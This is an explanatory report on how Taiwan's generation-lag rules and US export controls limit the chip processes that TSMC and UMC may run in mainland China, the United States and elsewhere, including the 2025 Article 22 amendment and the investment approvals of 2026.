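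This reading is sensible in that a fab takes two or three years to build, so a test at the date of application would have left Nanjing two or more generations behind when it opened. But it also meant that the commission approved the fab based on a forecast. Such forecasts can be wrong. Intel's 10-nanometer process, due at about the same time, arrived years late. If TSMC had been delayed in the same way, the government would have had to choose between holding back a finished $3 billion fab and letting it run TSMC's best process. TSMC kept to its schedule, and by the end of 2018 it was making 7-nanometer chips in Taiwan.

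In 2021, TSMC committed another $2.88 billion to doubling the Nanjing fab's capacity, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), this time using an older 28-nanometer process. TSMC was already producing 5-nanometer chips in Taiwan, so the new lines easily passed the generation test. The expansion still needed the ministry's consent as a new investment. The ministry apparently gave it, since the fab now makes 28-nanometer chips.

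This second project shows a limit of the generation-lag rule. For carmakers and many makers of household electronics, 28 nanometers is good enough, and a fab that serves them competes with Taiwanese fabs on cost rather than technology. The rule limits only how advanced a process can be, so only the ministry's review of each investment can restrain this kind of expansion, however large.

### UMC in Xiamen

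UMC's joint venture in Xiamen can help show whether officials measured the lag from the best process in Taiwan or from each company's own best process. Under the first measure, UMC could have made 28-nanometer chips in Xiamen from the start, because TSMC already had a 16-nanometer process. Under the second, UMC would have had to wait, because 28 nanometers was its newest process in volume production when the fab opened in late 2016.

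UMC did wait to bring its 28-nanometer process to Xiamen. The fab opened with 40- and 55-nanometer processes, the most advanced that a one-generation lag behind UMC's own technology allowed. UMC began volume production at 14 nanometers in Taiwan in early 2017, and Xiamen added 28 nanometers later that year. (UMC had skipped 20 nanometers, so 28 was one generation behind 14.) The sequence fits the wording that Li reported, but it does not prove that the rule caused the delay. New fabs often begin with a process that their engineers know well, so UMC might have started at 40 nanometers anyway.

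TSMC and UMC also reached a one-generation lag in different ways. TSMC got approval for 16 nanometers while that was still its newest process, based on a promise about 2018. UMC moved 28 nanometers to Xiamen only after 14 nanometers was in production. Construction time may explain the difference, since UMC already had a running fab to upgrade and no reason to seek approval years ahead.

The joint venture was meant to be temporary. UMC's agreement with its Chinese partners let it buy back their shares seven years after they had paid in their capital, which made July 2022 the earliest date, according to Liu. UMC used the option as soon as it could. The fab earned 213 million yuan in the first half of that year. When the Investment Commission approved the purchase, it asked UMC to invest NT$130 billion in Taiwan, about six times the price of the shares.

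UMC became the sole owner of its Xiamen fab, as TSMC had been in Nanjing from the start. It is less clear whether the Xiamen fab then counted toward the quota of three. According to Lee and Li's summary of the 2015 amendment, the quota applies to companies that Taiwanese investors newly establish on the mainland. On that reading, a buyout would not count, so a company could build a 12-inch fab with a Chinese partner, buy the partner out later, and own the fab outside the quota.

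### Which government sets the limit now

In October 2022 the United States began restricting TSMC's and UMC's mainland operations much more directly than Taiwan did. The US Commerce Department required a license to send China advanced chips or the equipment for making them, including chips that foreign companies make with US technology. It widened the controls a year later. Every advanced fab needs US equipment, so Washington could now decide what a Taiwanese fab in China could install, regardless of what Taipei had approved.

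The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 adds a second limit. Companies that accept its subsidies may not expand production of chips more advanced than 28 nanometers in China for ten years, as the Control Yuan noted in its 2025 report. TSMC has accepted subsidies for its Arizona fabs, so it has little room to add 16-nanometer capacity in Nanjing, even though Taiwan's generation test would allow it.

The equipment controls changed little at Nanjing at first because TSMC soon obtained an exemption called "validated end-user" status, which let suppliers ship controlled goods to a named site without a license for each shipment. In September 2025 the US government told TSMC that it would end this status on December 31, according to The Japan Times (2025). It was also ending the status for Samsung and SK Hynix, the two South Korean memory-chip makers with large fabs in China. TSMC had warned in its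 annual report that it could lose the exemption at any time, heise online's *Fab in China* reported.

Without the exemption, TSMC would have needed licenses for spare parts and chemicals as well as new machines. A fab uses parts and chemicals constantly, so a delay of a few weeks could have stopped production. Customers also worried that the change would freeze Nanjing's output of 16- and 28-nanometer chips at its existing level. Roger Luo, the president of TSMC's Chinese business, dismissed these concerns and said supplies were secure, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Dismisses Nanjing Risks as VEU Expires* (2025).

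The Commerce Department avoided a stoppage by granting TSMC an annual license for 2026, which lets suppliers ship controlled goods to Nanjing without individual licenses. TSMC said this "ensures uninterrupted fab operations", Business Recorder reported. Day to day, the license works much like the old exemption, but it expires, so TSMC must apply again for 2027. Each renewal gives Washington a chance to change the terms or demand something in return.

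The license probably does not allow TSMC to upgrade the fab. When the United States withdrew the exemptions, it was expected to license existing operations but refuse requests to expand or upgrade, according to Particle's news summary, *U.S. Revokes TSMC's Fast-Track China Export Status, Forcing Licenses for Nanjing Fab*. SK Hynix has since had similar trouble. It also received an annual license, but in November 2026 Washington was still withholding approval for US equipment the company needed at its Dalian plant, according to Sherri Wang's (2026) *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan*.

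TSMC began volume production at 2 nanometers in Taiwan in late 2025, so Taiwan's one-generation lag rule would by itself permit 3-nanometer production on the mainland. The Nanjing fab is far behind that limit and still mainly makes 16-nanometer and older chips. US rules therefore restrict the fab's technology more tightly than Taiwan's do. Taiwan can still veto new investment, even in a project that Washington is willing to license.

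### The US rules of November 2026

The newest US rules, in force since November 19, 2026, apply to customers rather than equipment. Previously, TSMC could check the computing power and other features of a Chinese company's design and make the chip if it fell below the US thresholds. It can no longer rely on that check for affected Chinese customers, and US regulators presume that their advanced chips need an export license, according to AsiaOne's *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). The presumption covers 16- and 14-nanometer processes, which are about a decade old and also used for phone, television and car chips, as Morales (2026) pointed out in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*.

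TSMC responded by halting affected orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer obtained a US license. It generally limited those customers to 28- and 40-nanometer chips that need neither advanced packaging nor high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI processors use. It also told staff to look more closely at customers' owners, locations and shipping routes.

Press accounts of these instructions do not mention Nanjing, but the fab is exposed. The instructions sort orders by process and customer, and Nanjing's main process is 16 nanometers, which TSMC brought there to serve Chinese designers. Not all of that work is at risk, since the US list of approved designers includes companies such as Taiwan's MediaTek, though no mainland company. The loss to TSMC as a whole would be small because Nanjing brings in only about 2.4% of the company's revenue, according to DIGITIMES.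 Some customers may move to the fab's 28-nanometer lines, but they would have to redesign their chips and accept lower speed or efficiency.

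## Applying the generation lag to fabs in the United States and elsewhere

In January 2025 Taiwan's economics ministry announced that TSMC was free to make 2-nanometer chips in the United States. Until then, the ministry said, chipmakers had to keep their overseas fabs at least two generations behind those in Taiwan. "Those were old-time rules," the minister, J.W. Kuo, told reporters, according to the Taipei Times. Kuo wanted private companies to make such decisions themselves.

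TSMC was then planning to spend more than $65 billion on three fabs in Arizona. The first would start making 4-nanometer chips in the first half of 2025. The second would start making 3- and 2-nanometer chips in 2028, and the third would start making 2-nanometer or more advanced chips by the end of the decade.

Kuo was lifting a restriction that Taiwan's published rules had never imposed. The generation lag came from guidelines on investment in mainland China. For investments in other countries, companies needed prior approval only above NT$1.5 billion (about $46 million), whatever the technology, as the Taipei Times explained later that year. The ministry could have used that approval to hold back TSMC's American fabs, and perhaps did so informally. But Kuo spoke as if the mainland lag had always covered every overseas fab.

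### From "old-time rules" to N-1

In early March 2025, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, announced at the White House with President Donald Trump that the company would invest another $100 billion in three more fabs, two packaging plants and a research center. Taiwan's government had kept in touch with TSMC about the project but learned only from the announcement that the deal was final. Kuo told legislators that the ministry would still review it, and that approval was 99.9% certain. The Taipei Times reported that Kuo also said TSMC could not possibly make 2- or 1.6-nanometer chips in the United States in 2026, and that a presidential spokesperson promised the most advanced processes would stay in Taiwan. Chuang and Hsiao report in *Taiwan reassures on advanced chip review rules* that officials also said Taiwan's technology restrictions were aimed at China, not the United States.

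That distinction lasted about a week. On March 12 Wang Hung-wei, a legislator from the opposition Kuomintang, asked whether the N-1 rule for TSMC's investments in China should apply equally to the United States. Liu Chin-ching, head of the National Development Council, the cabinet's planning agency, confirmed that the government would apply N-1 to TSMC's new American investment. Premier Cho Jung-tai agreed and said all companies must follow the relevant regulations when investing abroad, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan enforces protection rule on TSMC's U.S. investment* (2025). The relevant regulation at the time was the NT$1.5 billion threshold, which did not depend on chip generation.

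### What Article 22 requires

On April 18, 2025, the legislature amended Article 22 of the Industrial Innovation Act, giving the ministry broader powers. Cho told legislators at the final reading that the government wanted to apply N-1 to TSMC, as heise's *TSMC not allowed to produce chips with cutting-edge tech in the US* reported.

Under the text promulgated on May 7, a company must get the ministry's approval before investing abroad if any one of three conditions holds:

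- The investment is in a specified country or region.
- It involves a specified industry or technology.
- It reaches a specified amount.

Companies need only report other investments afterward. Because one condition is enough, even a small investment in a specified technology would need approval.

After consulting other agencies, the ministry may refuse an application, approve part of it, or approve it with conditions. It can do so on four grounds: harm to national security, harm to the economy, conflict with Taiwan's treaties or agreements, or a serious unresolved labor dispute that the applicant caused by breaking labor law. Legislative documents give the example of a company that maliciously closes factories and moves its capital out, according to *Corporate Double Exposure* (Lee 2025), a legal analysis of the reform.

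The first two grounds are broad enough to support a generation lag. The ministry could find that a 2-nanometer fab in Arizona would harm the economy by giving away Taiwan's lead, and approve it on condition that TSMC first bring a newer process into production at home. If an approved overseas business later comes to harm security or the economy, the ministry can order the company to make changes or, in serious cases, to withdraw its investment. That power would have been useful with TSMC's Nanjing fab, which the ministry approved based on a forecast.

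A company that invests without approval can be fined NT$50,000 to NT$1 million (just over $30,000). The ministry can also set a deadline for the company to correct, stop or withdraw the investment. Each time the company misses a deadline, it risks another fine of NT$500,000 to NT$10 million (about $307,000). Companies that ignore the conditions of an approval face the same larger fines. *Rethinking Taiwan's Investment Security Strategy*, an article from the Global Taiwan Institute, a Washington think tank, criticizes the law for its low cap on fines, but cites only the cap on the first fine. The criticism still holds for a company like TSMC, since Kuo put the price of a 2-nanometer fab at $28 billion to $30 billion. The act has no equivalent of the two-year prison term in the law on mainland investment.

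Article 22 does not mention chips, nodes or generations. The ministry could impose a lag only through the regulations that the article requires it to write, or through the conditions of a particular approval. The premier first stated N-1 for the United States as a policy, and the amendment gave the ministry a way to enforce it without making it law.

The legislature left the cabinet to choose when Article 22 and its penalties would take effect, as the ministry's English text, the *Industrial Innovation Statute* (2025), confirms. Tom's Hardware, in *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'*, expected them to take effect by the end of 2025, while a United Daily News report that Nenni reposted on a chip industry forum gave then as the earliest date. But according to *Taiwan Trends and Developments* (Mao, Yu and Tien, 2026), an investor guide by three lawyers at Lee and Li, the cabinet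 had still not set a date. The NT$1.5 billion rule remained in force, and the ministry had yet to define the countries, technologies and amounts. It is unclear whether the cabinet has set a date since.

### The list of core technologies

The "specified technologies" may be those on the 2023 list of national core technologies under the National Security Act, which includes chipmaking at 14 nanometers and below. Based on a legal summary on the forum SemiWiki, the list also appears to cover some kinds of chip packaging, the design of high-performance AI chips, and chips made from gallium nitride and silicon carbide.

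The National Science and Technology Council, the cabinet's science agency, decides what goes on the list. The designation rules set up a panel of 21 to 27 members under the council's minister. The members come from research agencies and institutes, industry, academia, and the bodies responsible for defense, intelligence, policing, justice and mainland affairs. A separate office tracks technological developments and proposes items.

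Unlike a generation lag, the list has a fixed 14-nanometer threshold, so it covers more of TSMC's production with each new node. It covers the 4-nanometer process in Arizona but not the 16-nanometer process in Nanjing. But the list does not stop TSMC from using its own technology in its own foreign fabs, because the law behind it targets theft.

If the ministry adopted the list for Article 22, every modern TSMC fab abroad would need approval regardless of cost. The list would determine which projects the ministry reviews, but the ministry would still have to decide how far their technology must lag behind Taiwan's.

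### N-2 and the disputed history

Late in 2025, Lin Fa-cheng, a deputy minister of the National Science and Technology Council, described a stricter policy under which TSMC could take abroad only technology two generations behind its best, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban*. Lin said that if TSMC developed a 1.2- or 1.4-nanometer process in Taiwan, it could use its 1.6-nanometer process abroad.

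This example fits N-2 only if 1.2 nanometers is the newest process, which puts 1.6 two generations behind, with 1.4 in between. If 1.4 is the newest, 1.6 is only one generation behind, which is N-1. Lin's agency also does not approve investments. The economics ministry does, and one of its officials, Chou Yu-hsin, said only that existing law would govern TSMC's future projects in the United States and that the ministry would review those above certain thresholds. N-2 therefore had even less official support than N-1, which the premier had backed.

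Accounts of the earlier practice also conflict:

| Source | Earlier rule, as described |
|---|---|
| Economics ministry, January 2025 | Two generations behind, for overseas fabs |
| Wang Hung-wei, March 2025 | One generation behind, for fabs in China |
| Tom's Hardware on the 2025 amendment | No explicit limit on exporting chip processes |
| Tom's Hardware on N-2, late 2025 | One generation behind, for exports in general |

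The official record supports Wang on mainland China, but for the rest of the world it supports the account that describes no explicit limit. The ministry seems to have taken the two-generation condition for the mainland, which it had relaxed in 2015, and described it as a worldwide rule. Later in the year, Tom's Hardware made a similar mistake with the one-generation rule that had replaced the two-generation condition.

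### Counting generations in Arizona

TSMC's 4-nanometer process, which it uses in Arizona, is a refinement of its 5-nanometer process and belongs to the same generation. Its newest process in volume production in Taiwan is 2 nanometers, and the 3-nanometer generation comes between them. The Arizona fab is therefore two generations behind and satisfies either rule.

TSMC's second Arizona fab is harder to judge. TSMC plans to start making 3-nanometer chips there in 2027, a year earlier than it had planned in March 2025. That is one generation behind 2 nanometers, so it would satisfy N-1 but not N-2. But if TSMC's 1.6-nanometer process, A16, counts as a new generation and is in production in Taiwan by then, 3 nanometers would be two generations behind and would also satisfy N-2.

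A16 could be counted as a version of 2 nanometers or as a separate generation. Technically, it is an improved 2-nanometer process with backside power delivery, which means the power wires run along the back of the chip and leave more room for other wiring on the front. But TSMC gives it its own name and number, and Lin's example treated 1.6 nanometers as a separate step. Officials have no published definition of a generation to apply.

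The same question affects TSMC's later plans. The table below assumes that A16 is in production in Taiwan by 2027 and that A14, a 1.4-nanometer process, follows in 2028, as TSMC plans.

| Process in Arizona | Newest process in Taiwan | Lag if A16 is a version of 2 nanometers | Lag if A16 is a new generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nanometers, now | 2 nanometers | Two generations | Two generations |
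| 3 nanometers, 2027 | A16 | One | Two |
| 2 nanometers, once A14 is in production | A14 | One | Two |
| A16, once A14 is in production | A14 | One | One |

N-1 would allow every step in the table and would mainly affect timing. In March 2025 TSMC expected its second Arizona fab to use the 3-nanometer, 2-nanometer and A16 processes, with production starting in 2028. If the fab began making A16 chips before A14 was ready in Taiwan, it would match the most advanced fab there, and the ministry would have to delay it or waive the rule. N-2 would delay A16 longer under either count, until TSMC had a successor to A14 in production.

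N-1 has little effect because it matches what TSMC already does. As heise explains, TSMC develops each process at its research centers in Taiwan and starts production nearby. To keep costs down, it moves the process to an American fab years later, once it is running smoothly. The rule matters even less in Europe, where TSMC's joint venture in Germany planned to start with 28 to 12 nanometer processes, mostly for carmakers. TSMC's fabs in Japan also used older technology in 2025.

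N-1 would start to restrict TSMC if this pattern changed, for example if American customers or officials demanded a new process in Arizona at the same time as in Taiwan.

### The approvals of 2026

On July 2, 2026, the ministry approved $20 billion for TSMC's Arizona subsidiary to pay for 12-inch fabs and advanced packaging plants. The approval was the sixth for the subsidiary and raised the total to $44 billion, according to the Central News Agency. The agency's summary of the decision gives no limit on which process the fabs may use.

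Two weeks later Wei announced that TSMC would invest a further $100 billion in the United States for packaging plants and several fabs at 2 nanometers and beyond. Liu (2026) reports in *TSMC boosts US manufacturing as Taiwan chip designers wait on moving production* that TSMC cited strong demand from its major American customers. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026) reports that the cabinet responded the same day that it would work to keep TSMC's most advanced technology in Taiwan. Taken literally, this promise amounts to N-1, since it keeps only the newest generation at home. The new investment does not necessarily break it, because a 2-nanometer fab that opens after A14 enters production in Taiwan would be at least one generation behind.

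On July 22 Lu Yu-ling, a Kuomintang legislator, asked the economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, whether TSMC had submitted this $100 billion and the $100 billion of 2025 for review, according to SETN's *台積電加碼赴美惹「掏空台灣」疑慮！龔明鑫掛「這1」保證* (2026). By late September the ministry's total for approved TSMC investments in the United States since 2020 was still $44 billion, while TSMC's planned investment in Arizona had grown to $265 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026). The ministry had evidently approved nothing more since July 2.

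The ministry approves the equity capital that TSMC puts into its American subsidiary. The $265 billion is the total TSMC intends to spend over many years, and the subsidiary can also pay for construction with loans, subsidies and its own earnings. Much of that spending may therefore never come before the ministry as a separate application, so the difference of $221 billion is not evidence that TSMC lacked permission.

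Because the ministry approves capital in installments, it has had six chances to set conditions since December 2020. But its bargaining position weakens as construction proceeds, because refusing a later installment could leave TSMC with half-built fabs. Kuo's 99.9% figure suggests that the ministry did not seriously consider refusing even at the start.

### Whether to treat the United States like China

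Wang's question in March 2025 was hard to answer because the military reason for the lag hardly applies to the United States, which sells Taiwan weapons, but the economic reason does. Taiwan would lose engineers, suppliers and the newest processes if they moved to Phoenix, just as it would if they moved to Nanjing.

The government relied mainly on the economic reason in 2025. According to Lee, the amendment's stated purpose in legislative documents is to prevent an outflow of critical technologies that could weaken Taiwan's industry. The Global Taiwan Institute reports that businesses initially disliked the reform but warmed to it, partly because they were anxious about TSMC's $100 billion plan. The institute thinks the emphasis on the economy is wrong. It notes that other democracies increasingly use investment reviews to keep military technology from hostile states, and it wants Taiwan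 to do the same, including in its separate laws on investment in China. A generation lag for fabs in the United States does little toward that goal.

Supporters of a lag also make an argument often called the "silicon shield", that other countries have a strong interest in preventing a war over Taiwan because Taiwanese companies make nearly 90% of the world's advanced chips. Cho made a version of this argument in March 2025, warning that disruption in Taiwan would affect the whole world, including China, and saying that Taiwan had to remain the leader in manufacturing. Keeping research in Taiwan is part of the same strategy. Lin stressed that most of TSMC's research staff remain there, which makes it likely that the next process will start there too.

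A generation lag only partly protects this bargaining power, because it does not limit how much companies can produce abroad. If TSMC built enough capacity in Arizona to meet American demand for every process but the newest, it would comply with N-1, and its American customers would depend much less on Taiwan. Article 22 has no equivalent of the mainland fab quota, although the ministry could refuse a very large project on economic grounds.

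One objection to a strict lag is that it could push some of TSMC's American customers toward Intel or Samsung. Kuo defended the Arizona fabs by pointing out that 60% of the world's chip design companies are American. US pressure also makes it harder for Taiwan to refuse permission for advanced fabs there. Trump said in March 2025 that TSMC could avoid high tariffs by investing in the United States, and he was still talking about tariffs on Taiwanese chips after TSMC had promised to invest. Taiwan also relies on the United States for its defense, so blocking a fab that an American president had announced in person would carry risks well beyond the chip industry.

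Lee argues that companies now face wide official discretion at home as well as conflicting rules abroad, and that governments may come to use companies as instruments of national strategy. In TSMC's case, an official could approve or refuse a 3-nanometer fab under N-2 by deciding how to classify A16. That flexibility helps a government that must reassure voters in Taiwan without provoking Washington, but it makes it hard for TSMC to plan a fab that takes years to build.
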